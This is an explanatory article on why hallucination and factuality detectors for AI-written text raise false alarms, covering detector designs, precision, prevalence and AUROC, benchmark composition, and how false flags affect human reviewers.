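# The cost of false alarms in hallucination and factuality detectors

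## How factuality detectors work and why they flag true statements

Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes write statements that sound right but are wrong. Researchers call these hallucinations. The term covers two faults that often occur together but can occur separately. A statement can be false, or it can go beyond what its source supports, as when a summary of a medical record mentions a drug that isn't in the record. A hallucination detector, or factuality detector, is a program that scores AI-written text for one or both faults and flags whatever scores too high. Some detectors run inside products and check answers before users see them. Researchers use others to label answers in benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models and methods.

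Detectors miss some errors and also raise false alarms, which are flags on correct statements. The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the flag is used. A reviewer may waste time checking the sentence, a program may rewrite a correct answer, or a model in training may learn to avoid answering. False alarms have several causes, and reducing them requires knowing which one is responsible. For example, improving the search index will not help if the detector is counting "I don't know" as an error.

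### One sentence through a detector

vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, explains its detector HaluGate with an example about the Eiffel Tower. A user asks for the tower's construction date. The model looks the tower up in a database, which returns the years 1887 to 1889, a height of 330 metres and the location, Paris. The model then answers that the tower dates from 1950, stands 500 metres tall and is in Paris.

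A detector that works claim by claim first splits this answer into separately checkable claims about the date, the height and the location. It finds evidence on each claim, in this case the database record, and scores how badly the claim fits that evidence. It flags any claim whose score reaches a threshold. The date and the height conflict with the record, so they score high and the detector flags them, while the location matches the record and passes.

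HaluGate first uses a small classifier to check whether the user's request calls for facts, to avoid false alarms on requests such as poems. Another model then scores every token (a word or fragment of a word) in the answer, applies a default threshold of 0.8 and joins neighbouring suspect tokens into phrases. Finally, a model compares each phrase with the record. If the record supports the phrase, HaluGate drops the flag. If the record contradicts it, HaluGate reports an error. If the record does neither, the model labels the phrase "neutral", and HaluGate reports it as unverifiable, at a lower severity.

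Many false alarms come from that neutral class. Suppose the model had added that the tower was built for the 1889 World's Fair. That is true, but the detector could still flag it because the record doesn't mention a fair. By the project's own figures, about a third of flags were false alarms before the last comparison filtered them. The project doesn't report the rate for the complete system.

Splitting an answer into claims can itself cause false alarms. For example, an answer may correctly repeat a guideline that recommends a drug only for patients over 75. If the splitter drops the age condition, the checker receives a broader claim that the answer never made, and rejects it. For this reason, Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test detectors, treat splitting as part of the measurement. How small the claims are, how much context each one keeps and which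 statements count as checkable all change the result, so scores from systems with different splitting rules are not interchangeable.

### Counting hits and false alarms

A detector has four possible outcomes for each item. It can flag an error (a hit), flag correct text (a false alarm), let an error through (a miss), or let correct text through (a correct pass).

In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) took 300 questions from three public datasets, had three small language models answer each one, and had a human annotator mark which of the 900 answers contained a factual error. They then gave the same answers to automatic detectors, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which they instructed to call any claim a hallucination if the dataset's short reference answer did not support it. For the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B, the error counts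 are as follows.

| | Annotator found an error | Annotator found no error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 flagged the answer | 133 hits | 110 false alarms |
| GPT-5.4 passed the answer | 1 miss | 56 correct passes |

Three ratios summarise such a table:

- Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags, hits / (hits + misses). Here it is 133/134, or 99%.
- Precision is the share of flags that mark real errors, hits / (hits + false alarms). Here it is 133/243, or 55%.
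- The false positive rate is the share of correct items that the detector flags, false alarms / (false alarms + correct passes). Here it is 110/166, or 66%.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which is 110 out of 243, or 45%. The two figures have the same numerator but different denominators, so they can differ widely. Precision also depends on how common errors are. Nearly half of the Llama answers contained an error, and this detector's precision would be lower on answers that were mostly right.

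The human labels contain some errors. A second annotator independently checked 300 of the 900 answers and agreed with the first on 271. A few of the 110 false alarms may therefore be correct flags that the first annotator wrongly rejected, though hardly enough to change the overall result.

Studies that compare many detectors often report AUROC, which does not require choosing a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucinated answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. AUROC is useful for ranking detectors, but it does not measure how many false alarms a detector will raise at the threshold used in practice.

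### What the score is made of

Detectors differ mainly in the evidence they use to score a statement, and each type of evidence can lead them to flag true statements for a different reason.

An entailment model, which HaluGate uses for its final comparison, estimates whether one text implies another. It does not check whether either text is true, so it can flag a true statement that the first text does not imply. Valjakka and colleagues ran an entailment model on the same 300 Llama answers, with the short reference answer as the first text. It missed only one error, but it flagged 155 of the 166 correct answers. Even the best threshold they could find with hindsight, 0.01, close to the bottom of the scale, produced 62 false alarms and 32 misses. This is a harsh test, since a reference answer may be a single name, which implies very little. A full document would give the model more information.

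Developers can instead ask a general language model to act as judge and tell it in plain words what to look for. However, models can apply the same instructions differently. Under the instructions that led GPT-5.4 to raise 110 false alarms, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 raised 27 on the same answers, but it missed 16 errors, while GPT-5.4 missed one. Both were frontier models when the study ran, so general ability does not explain the gap. A weak judge can raise few false alarms but miss most errors. When Valjakka and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to flag only factual errors, it raised 2 false alarms on another model's 300 answers and missed 117 of about 153 errors.

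A detector that looks up its own evidence, in search results or a database, can also fail at retrieval. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) warns that a mistake in retrieving evidence, interpreting the claim or reaching the verdict can make the whole check unreliable. *MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) shows how fragile retrieval is. It describes an offline Android assistant of the same name for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar, which answers from 87 guideline documents. Ren asked it about the same case twice, describing a pregnant patient first with "severe nausea" and then with "hyperemesis gravidarum", the clinical term for severe vomiting in pregnancy. The lay wording retrieved a passage on management that named promethazine and other drugs. The clinical term retrieved a definition from the same source, a student exercise and a general passage that mentioned an unnamed antiemetic. A checker with only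 the second set of passages would find no support for a correct claim about promethazine, even though the collection contained it. On Ren's retrieval benchmark, MAM-AI's search tool placed a complete and specific passage among its top three results for only about 70% of queries. Lawyers face the same problem when a citation checker's database lacks a genuine court decision.

Some detectors use no outside evidence. They ask the model the same question several times and measure how far its answers agree, on the theory that invented answers vary more than learned ones. How well this works depends on the subject. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, tested 16 detectors on 17 datasets and gave the sampling methods five extra answers per question. With the model Llama-3.1-8B, a version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for contradictions between samples reached an AUROC of 0.81 on mathematics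 but 0.53, barely better than chance, on theorem-based science questions. Sampling raises false alarms when a question has several good answers, or when the model is unsure but happens to be right. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, tested a method that measures how much a model's internal activity varies over ten samples, using questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its AUROC was 0.27, which means it usually rated true answers as less reliable than false ones. They attribute this to the model repeating common myths consistently.

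The last family of detectors uses a language model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes while producing an answer. A researcher can train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from those numbers whether the answer is a hallucination. Probes produced some of the best scores in the tests by Li and colleagues. One of them, SAPLMA, reached an AUROC of 0.93 on tool-use tasks with Llama-3.1-8B, though only 0.67 on summaries. Hussain and Kantarcioglu doubt that such high scores always reflect an ability to detect hallucinations. On HaluEval, a popular benchmark, a simple comparison of the answers' wording scored 0.98 without any access to the model. Their own probe scored 0.96 there, but 0.62 once the model had to write fresh answers. Probes also did poorly on datasets they hadn't trained on. One scored 0.80 on the benchmark it had trained on, but 0.52 on a set of answers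 drawn from source documents and 0.48 on legal questions. A probe that has learned patterns specific to one dataset will flag a true statement elsewhere if it resembles the errors the probe trained on.

The two studies disagree on how well SAPLMA performs on RAGTruth, that same set of document-based answers. It scored 0.78 in Li and colleagues' tests and 0.46 in Hussain and Kantarcioglu's. The studies used different models, and Li and colleagues took their labels from GPT-4o-mini, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu used labels from human experts. It is not clear which difference matters most. Li and colleagues do show that no type of detector is best in every case. For one small model, the averages for detectors that see only text, those that see word probabilities and those that see internal states were within one point of each other on a 100-point scale. The type of detector therefore does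 not by itself determine how many false alarms it will raise.

### Where the false alarms come from

The simplest cause is misreading, where the detector has evidence that supports the claim but flags the claim anyway. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, call this a verifier error in their audit of a system that checks each claim against five short guideline passages. The task is hard because the checker has to determine whether a passage concerns the same kind of patient, whether two units or phrasings are equivalent, and whether an apparent conflict is real or came from the way the answer was split into claims.

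A detector can also mistake a quoted claim for the writer's own. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector for hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, which its developers ran on 13,803 reviews written by people for the 2024 NeurIPS conference. When they inspected 200 flagged cases by hand, they found that some of the false alarms came from reviewers quoting an exaggerated claim from the paper under review. The claim was unsupported, but it was the paper's, and the reviewer may well have quoted it in order to object.

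Detectors that rely on matching can flag legitimate paraphrases as errors. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) compares an automatic detector for financial text with human labels. In one of its checks, six of seven false alarms came from correct figures that the model had written as currency amounts, such as "$X million". In another, eight of nine came from faithful paraphrases of statements in the source. The validation sample was small, so the proportions are rough, but the cause is fairly clear. These detectors can also flag correct inferences. If a record gives a temperature of 39.5 °C and the summary mentions a fever, the summary is accurate, but a detector that looks for matching words may flag "fever" because the source doesn't contain it.

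Detectors can also flag refusals and incomplete answers for what they leave out. An answer that only tells a nurse to consult a doctor may be useless, but it contains no invented facts. Ren encountered this problem while testing whether models stay within their sources. Three models answered 2,989 questions on maternal and newborn care under three sets of instructions, with the right guideline passages provided. Lynx-70B, a detector that Patronus AI built to check whether answers stay within their sources, then passed or failed each answer. Ren reports precision of 0.36 to 0.57 across the test conditions, so in the worst condition nearly two in three flags were false. Lynx had failed answers for being incomplete or for declining to answer.

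To remedy this, Ren had OpenAI's gpt-5 reread every answer that Lynx had failed and sort it as a contradiction, an unsupported addition, an omission, a refusal or unclear. Ren counted only contradictions and unsupported additions as hallucinations. For Gemma 4 E4B, the model that MAM-AI uses, under its basic instructions, gpt-5 found 51 contradictions, 28 unsupported additions, 63 omissions and 27 refusals, so more than half of the sorted flags did not involve invented content. The published counts do not always fit the stated precision range. For the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, they imply a precision of around 0.9, probably because that model hardly ever refused or left things out. Lynx's false alarms seem to have depended heavily on how cautious the tested model was.

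Ren had planned to use another model, gpt-oss-120b, as the hallucination judge, but it failed validation because it showed the same confusion as Lynx. Benchmark scores can miss this problem altogether. Li and colleagues remove abstentions from their test data before scoring, which is reasonable for comparing detectors on real answers, but a good score there doesn't show how a detector will treat "I am not sure".

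Detectors can also flag true statements because they treat missing evidence as disproof. In a second measurement, Ren had gpt-5 recheck 50 of the answers Lynx had passed in each condition against the same three guideline passages, then scaled up the result to estimate what Lynx had missed. For Qwen3.5-397B under the most demanding instructions, this estimate was 96% unfaithful answers, while the sorted flags had given 0.97%, the lowest rate in the whole test. Ren's explanation is that Qwen wrote the longest answers, which contained a good deal of sound clinical detail that was not in the three short passages. The strict check counted each such detail as an unsupported addition. Ren concluded that the estimate measured answer length and discarded it.

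A detector may check a claim against the wrong source or the wrong edition. Masimov and colleagues used guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology, which revises them every few years, so a claim can follow a different edition from the one on file. They call this a version mismatch and count it separately from a true hallucination. They also count separately from hallucinations any claims that an outside source confirms and their own collection does not contradict. A version mismatch is not always a false alarm. A doctor would want the flag if the answer repeats a treatment threshold that the society has since changed, but the flag is wrong if the answer is current and the checker's copy is old. The score does not distinguish these two cases.

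### Unsupported and false are different verdicts

In one case from Ren's collection of guidelines, even the right answer depends on the document. Midwives start charting the progress of labour when the active phase begins. Suppose a nurse asks when the active phase begins, and the assistant answers that it begins when the cervix has opened to 5 cm. The detector flags this answer because its evidence, the World Health Organization's *Midwifery Education Modules*, puts the start at 4 cm.

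If "hallucination" means a statement that departs from its source, the flag is correct. But the same organisation's *Labour Care Guide* starts the active phase at 5 cm, so on a ward that follows that guide, the answer is right and the flag is a false alarm. If the two documents were swapped, an answer of 4 cm would be flagged in the same way. Ren confirmed 16 such conflicts, each between two passages that the model had received together. Whichever passage the model followed, a checker could flag its answer for contradicting the other. Ren's main results still include all 16 as hallucinations, even after the second model had sorted the flags. Ren leaves clinicians to judge whether the differences matter for patients.

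Most disagreements between the two meanings are less dramatic. Valjakka and colleagues define both precisely. Under the source definition, an answer is a hallucination if it contains at least one claim that the reference does not support. Under the truth definition, it is a hallucination only if at least one claim contradicts the reference or states a specific, checkable detail that is false. The definitions agree on wrong answers and on right answers with nothing added, but they differ on right answers with a true extra detail. For example, if a model is asked for the colour of a clear sky and answers "blue", then correctly names the shade as cerulean, the source definition counts the answer as a hallucination because the reference, "blue", does not include the shade.

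The choice of definition strongly affects the number of false alarms. Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 new instructions based on the truth definition and had it judge the same 300 Llama answers again. False alarms fell from 110 to 20, precision rose from 55% to 86%, and the false positive rate dropped from 66% to 12%. However, misses rose from 1 to 13, and recall fell from 99% to 90%. Because the new instructions were also longer and more detailed, the researchers ran a control with a smaller model, GPT-5-mini. More detailed instructions that kept the source definition brought no detectable improvement. In a further test, they kept the source definition but removed the extra material from the answers, and the false positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. This suggests that elaboration caused most of the false alarms in that test, though a fair number had some other cause.

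The source definition is still right for some tasks. A summary of a patient's record should contain only what is in the record, so even a true fact from elsewhere doesn't belong in it. But someone who asks an open question wants a true answer, whether or not a three-word reference covers it. The source definition can also miss errors. Belikova and Rykov note that a statement can be fully supported by its source and still be false, so a detector that checks only for support will pass a summary that repeats an error in the source. A precision figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition the labellers used.

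### What happens after a flag

Whoever deploys a detector must decide what a flag triggers. vLLM offers four settings for HaluGate. The software can put a warning in the response's technical header, where other programs can act on it but the user may never see it. It can also put the warning in the answer itself, replace the answer with an error message, or only log the flag. A hospital or law firm might prefer to highlight the suspect sentence for a human reviewer. Other systems delete the sentence or have a language model rewrite it. The cardiology system in Masimov and colleagues' audit does up to three rounds of rewriting, stopping early if the checker flags nothing more.

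Developers can also use a detector in training, penalising the model for every answer the detector flags. A false alarm then makes the model less likely to give the same correct answer to future users. When a flag only highlights text for review, a false alarm takes a little of the reviewer's time and leaves the text unchanged. When a flag leads to a rewrite, a false alarm can turn a correct sentence into a wrong one without anyone noticing.

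## Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

Most sentences in an AI-written clinical note are correct, so a detector has far more chances to raise a false alarm than to catch an error. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 450 notes from transcripts of primary care consultations. Two clinicians checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. Of the 12,999 sentences, 191 contained something the transcript did not support, a hallucination rate of 1.47%.

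Suppose a hospital runs a detector on 10,000 such sentences, and the detector flags 90% of the hallucinated sentences and 10% of the correct ones. About 147 sentences contain a hallucination, and the detector flags 132 of them. The other 9,853 are correct, and it flags 985 of those. Only 12% of the flags mark a real error, and a reviewer meets more than seven false alarms for each true one. Lower false positive rates change the picture a good deal:

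| False positive rate | True flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 132 | 985 | 12% |
| 1% | 132 | 99 | 57% |
| 0.1% | 132 | 10 | 93% |

The same steps work for any numbers. The share of all items that are errors and get a flag is prevalence × recall. The share that are correct and get a flag anyway is (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

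precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate)

The number of true flags per false alarm equals the number of errors per correct item, multiplied by the ratio of recall to the false positive rate. In the notes, there is one error for every 67 correct sentences, and the detector is nine times as likely to flag an error as a correct sentence, so the ratio is 9/67, or about one true flag for every seven or eight false ones. With 90% recall, the false positive rate would have to fall below about 1.3% before most flags were right. If the detector instead caught every error but kept its 10% false positive rate, precision would rise only from 12% to 13%.

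Precision is lower still for a reviewer who cares only about serious errors. Asgari and colleagues classed 84 of the 191 hallucinations as major, meaning they could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment if uncorrected. If the detector catches major and minor errors equally well, about 58 of its 1,117 flags (5%) at the 10% rate would mark major errors.

Prevalence can also change while the detector stays the same. Asgari and colleagues tried 18 combinations of prompts and workflows on 25 transcripts each. One structured prompt produced 9 hallucinations, while having the model break the transcript into short facts before writing the note produced 54. If the notes were of average length, the hypothetical detector's precision would be about 10% on the notes with 9 hallucinations and 42% on those with 54. Improving the prompt therefore lowers the detector's precision. Hallucination rates vary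 even more across studies. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, gives published rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. At 61.6%, 94% of the same detector's flags would be right.

*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured this effect outside language, using a program that scans stock-index futures prices for sudden jumps. The program treats each jump as a sign of an economic announcement, which can be checked against official records. On the Federal Reserve's meeting dates, all of which had announcements, none of its 126 flags was false. On the first Fridays of each month, when US jobs figures usually come out, 11 of 122 were false. On business days 6 to 16, when only about one day in ten brought new inflation figures, 487 of 596 were false. Averaging the precision on meeting dates and Fridays would have given an estimate of 95.5% for these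 business days, but the actual precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% the formula predicted. Testing on the meeting dates alone could not have revealed the problem, because a detector cannot raise a false alarm when every item is a true event.

### False alarms over a whole document

A doctor usually reads a whole note, and the notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences. If a detector's mistakes are independent of one another, it passes n correct sentences without a false alarm with probability (1 − false positive rate)^n. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore

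1 − (1 − false positive rate)^n

In a note of 29 correct sentences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 95% at a false positive rate of 10%, 25% at 1% and 3% at 0.1%. Length matters as much as the rate does. A report with 300 correct claims would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm even at a rate of 0.1%.

In practice the mistakes are seldom independent. Most of the false alarms over correct figures in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* came from one way of writing currency amounts, so they could cluster in documents full of such amounts. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they fall on fewer documents. At a 10% rate, the 29-sentence note gets 2.9 false alarms on average. If every affected note had six, fewer than half of the notes would have any. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), which tests detectors on models'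 step-by-step reasoning, measures the average length of an unbroken run of false alarms for this reason. Long runs suggest a systematic fault, which a developer may be able to find and fix, while isolated alarms look more like noise.

Real errors cluster too. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) describes a test in which three AI tools answered questions about a set of documents. Only 12 of 40 answers contained a hallucination, but those answers usually contained several, averaging four for Gemini, three for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, this clustering doesn't change precision per sentence, because the formula uses only totals, but it does change how many documents are clean. If the 191 hallucinated sentences in the clinical notes were scattered at random, about 157 of the 450 notes would contain at least one. If they came in threes, only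 about 64 would, and every flag in the other 386 notes would be a false alarm. Clustering would also give a reviewer who confirms one error in a note good reason to read the rest more carefully.

Some researchers have also found that errors build up towards the end of long answers. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026), however, found no steady rise in hallucinations among later claims, and no decline in the detectors' performance on them. A developer therefore can't assume that errors cluster in a particular way without checking the text at hand.

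### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC, the measure hallucination researchers report most often, compares one error with one correct item at a time, so the score is the same whether there is one correct item per error or 67. It also averages over every possible threshold, including many that nobody would use because they flag half of the correct text.

Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, two detectors with the same AUROC can produce very different numbers of false alarms. Consider two hypothetical detectors, each with an AUROC of 0.75. Detector A scores half of the errors above everything else, and its scores for the other half have the same distribution as its scores for correct text. Detector B scores half of the correct items below everything else, and its scores for the other half have the same distribution as its scores for errors. A reviewer who wants to catch half of the errors can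 do so with A without any false alarms. With B, the reviewer would also have to flag a quarter of all correct items, which gives a precision of about 3% at the error rate of the clinical notes.

A detector with a very high AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare. If the scores of errors and of correct sentences follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 that catches 90% of the errors also flags 30% of the correct sentences. At an error prevalence of 1.47%, only 4% of its flags are right. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 that catches the same share of errors flags 2.2% of the correct sentences, and only 38% of its flags are right.

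A detector can have a high AUROC and low precision, as Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) show in *External Observers May See More Clearly*. They trained classifiers on a small model's internal states to find the exact token at which a hallucination begins. These tokens made up 2.4% of the test set. The simplest classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 and a false positive rate, calculated from the reported figures, of only about 2%. Yet it found only 39% of the starting tokens, and 68% of its flags were wrong. The test is strict, because a flag that comes one token late counts as false even though it falls inside a real hallucination.

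A precision-recall curve shows this problem by plotting precision against recall as the threshold changes. The area under it summarizes the curve in one number. A detector that flags at random has a precision equal to the prevalence, so its area is about 0.024 in this test. The simplest classifier reached 0.33, far better than chance but well below a perfect score of 1.

Because the precision-recall area depends on prevalence, it is also hard to compare between tests. Gupta and Buscaldi used the same classifier to find the tokens that continue a hallucination after its start, which made up 27% of the test set. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.72, while its precision-recall area rose from 0.33 to 0.46. The area rose because there were many more continuation tokens to find, even though the classifier was worse at separating them from the rest.

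Researchers therefore disagree about which measure to prefer. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses AUROC because it holds up when one class is much larger than the other and needs no threshold, and Li and colleagues made it the main measure in their benchmark. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports both AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve, because precision and recall are especially useful when correct answers outnumber hallucinations. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a study of software for spotting early oesophageal cancer, argues that neither area is always better and that neither shows by itself how much work false alarms will cause. That seems right, since a measure that is insensitive to prevalence helps researchers compare detectors across datasets, but a hospital staffing a review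 desk needs to know how many flags to expect.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is more useful for that purpose. A developer might report, for example, that a detector catches 60% of errors while flagging 1% of correct sentences. Readers who can estimate the prevalence of errors in their own text can then put both figures into the formula to get the precision. The developer has to choose a false positive rate low enough to be useful, which depends on how much harm misses and false alarms do. The test set must also contain enough correct items to measure that rate, since one false alarm among 100 correct items is already 1%.

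### Test sets with too many errors

Benchmarks often contain a far higher share of errors than detectors have to check in real use. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) had five models that accept images answer 4,392 questions about pictures of the gut. Between 44% and 77% of the answers were hallucinated, depending on the model. These rates are high partly because the grading was strict. An automatic grader compared each answer with an expert-approved one, and any score below a perfect 1.0 counted as a hallucination.

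When most answers are hallucinated, even a useless detector can have a high precision-recall area. RadFlag had an area of 0.73 on answers from MedGemma-4B, 76.5% of which were hallucinated, but random flagging would have scored about 0.77. The failure was clearer from RadFlag's AUROC of 0.37, which means it tended to rate correct answers as more suspicious than wrong ones. Lawal and colleagues chose AUROC as their main measure because it is less sensitive to prevalence.

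Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, tested a hallucination detector on 131 hallucinated and 129 sound medical responses. Its recall was 83.2% and its precision 79.8%, which implies a false positive rate of about 20%. If its recall and false positive rate carried over to the clinical notes, precision would drop to about 6%. They might not carry over, because the hallucinated responses came from prompts on which older models had reliably failed, and the sound ones were near-ideal answers from another source. Everyday text contains many correct but untidy sentences, which a detector could wrongly flag more often.

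Asgari and colleagues needed 50 doctors and nearly 13,000 sentences to find 191 hallucinations, and few research groups can afford that. A test set with many errors can measure recall well for much less money, and with enough correct items it can measure the false positive rate too. But a detector's precision on such a set doesn't predict its precision on text with fewer errors. The same is true of a citation checker for legal briefs if its test set contains far more invented cases than real briefs do.

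False alarms also distort attempts to measure how often a model hallucinates. In the worked example the detector flags 11.2% of sentences, more than seven times the true error rate of 1.47%. Pan and colleagues adjust their estimates with the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a standard correction for imperfect tests:

estimated prevalence = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

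With the example's numbers, this gives (11.18% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), which is 1.47% again. But when errors are rare, the correction is very sensitive to small mistakes in the false positive rate. If the researcher assumed a rate of 11% instead of 10%, the estimate would fall to about 0.2%. Such a mistake matters much less for Pan and colleagues' hallucination rates, which mostly exceed 60%.

### Twenty hallucinations in 1,161 peer reviews

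*HalluPeer* includes a test on real text in which errors were rare. Two experts compared 1,161 authentic reviews from the NeurIPS 2024 conference with the papers under review, without relying on any detector's output, and found 20 hallucinations, a prevalence of 1.7%. The developers then ran several detectors on the same reviews. Two were versions of the open models Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-7B that the developers had fine-tuned on reviews into which a language model had inserted errors. The others worked from instructions alone. The comparison below uses the larger fine-tuned model because the smaller one did worse, with 16 hits and 264 false alarms.

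| Detector | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 | 3 | 3 | 85% |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 20 | 0 | 252 | 7.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, not fine-tuned | 19 | 1 | 337 | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20 | 0 | 376 | 5.1% |

Qwen3-32B with the same fine-tuning had a precision of 87% on a test set from the same conference, in which about half the reviews contained an inserted error. On authentic reviews, only 1.7% of which contained an error, precision was 7.4%. Most of this difference comes from prevalence. Even with the false positive rate from the artificial test, about 13%, precision would fall to about 10% at a prevalence of 1.7%. The rest comes from a higher false positive rate, as the detector flagged 22% of the correct authentic reviews. Similarly, experts who checked 200 flags from the larger NeurIPS collection confirmed only 11.

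Even when errors are rare, a detector's alarms can be mostly correct. Claude Opus 4.7 had a false positive rate of 0.3%, low enough to keep precision high at this prevalence. Its recall is uncertain because the test contained so few errors. Its 17 hits out of 20 are compatible with a true recall from about 62% to 97%, and the fine-tuned model's 20 out of 20 with a true recall above about 83%. Chance could therefore explain the difference of three hits, but not the gap between 3 and 252 false alarms.

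*HalluPeer* argues for using the fine-tuned model as a first screen, with a person or a stronger model making the final decision. The screen cuts 1,161 reviews to 272 without losing any of the known errors. If a conference would otherwise have people check every review, this saves more than three quarters of the work, and a precision of 7.4% is quite acceptable. But the screen creates 252 fruitless checks against long technical papers for a conference that would otherwise check no reviews.

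If Claude Opus 4.7 makes the final decision and gives the same verdicts as before, it will reject the same three real errors, and the screen will save only the cost of running the larger model on every review. A person might keep all 20 real errors, but would have to check 249 more false alarms than with Opus alone to find the extra three, or 83 for each one. At ten minutes a check, each extra error would take about 14 hours to find.

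An author whose paper might be rejected over an invented flaw could well think those hours worthwhile. But a conference that sends automatic warnings to reviewers should prefer Opus, because the fine-tuned model would wrongly flag more than one in five of the reviewers who had made no such error.

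## How false alarms change what human reviewers do

The estimate of 14 hours of checking for each extra error assumes that a person checks the 250th flag as carefully as the first, which may not be true. False alarms can make reviewers slower or less willing to act on later flags, including correct ones. A reviewer who trusts a detector may stop reading the text it leaves unflagged, and one who believes a false flag may change a correct sentence. Raising the detector's threshold saves reviewers time but also leaves more unflagged text, which a trusting reviewer may skip.

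Researchers have studied hospital alarms for decades, while experiments on flagged AI text are recent and mostly small. These experiments measure time, reliance and edits directly but do not test whether repeated false alarms weaken the response to later flags. The case for alert fatigue among people who check AI text therefore rests on studies of other kinds of alarm.

### The time each false alarm takes

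In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people verified long AI-written answers before handing them to an imaginary teammate. Participants had to make exactly five checks on each answer, for example by opening Wikipedia or asking another model. In one condition, the screen labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. On average in that condition, a check took 3.5 minutes and 1.75 of the five checks went to text that contained no error. If those checks took as long as the rest, each participant spent about six minutes of a 29-minute task on correct text.

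Checks can be much quicker when the evidence is easy to find. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people whether short AI-extracted answers, such as the location of a study, matched a popular science article. Participants took 46 seconds per answer with the full article and 33 seconds with three relevant passages. Checking the 985 false alarms in the earlier example of 10,000 clinical sentences would take 9 hours at 33 seconds each and more than 57 hours at 3.5 minutes each. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the time a false alarm takes clearly depends a great deal on how fast a reviewer can find the evidence.

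Even short checks can take hours a day when there are many of them. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, a primary care clinician estimated spending two to three minutes on each of 60 to 70 daily notifications, which comes to between two and three and a half hours a day on top of seeing patients. This is one person's estimate, but clinicians in every focus group said they had very little time for alerts.

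### Why doctors override drug alerts

Drug-safety alerts closely resemble flags on AI text and have been well studied. Prescribing software compares each order with the patient's record and warns the doctor about problems such as an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs, and the doctor can follow or override the warning. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, cite earlier research in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found nearly the same range across 23 studies. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that software at two Saudi hospitals produced 323 alerts for every 100 inpatient medication orders, and that clinicians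 overrode 95% of all alerts.

An override does not prove that the alert was false. In Poly and colleagues' review, the most common reasons for overrides included that the doctor would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. In such cases the interaction may be real, but the doctor has already allowed for it. Expert reviewers judged from 29% to 100% of overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

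Some overrides are dangerous mistakes. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in primary care practices. Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts. Researchers sampled 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68% of those overrides appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

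The same ambiguity applies when an editor dismisses a flag on an AI-written sentence. The editor may know the sentence is right, think the error is too small to fix, or not have looked. A developer who records every dismissal as a false alarm and retrains the detector on them could teach it to pass real errors that busy editors ignored.

### Do more alerts mean weaker responses?

A high override rate is also weak evidence of fatigue, because a doctor without fatigue would dismiss useless alerts too. Fatigue means that people respond less to equally useful alerts after receiving many others.

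Ancker and colleagues looked for this in three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The records included about 1.3 million reminders, such as a note that a patient was due for a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit, on average, were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats.

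But the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. Ancker and colleagues therefore favour overload, rather than gradual habituation, as the explanation. Their study is observational, so the clinicians with the most reminders may have differed in other ways, and repeated reminders may have deserved less attention. The researchers could confirm almost no fatigue effect for drug alerts, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of those to begin with.

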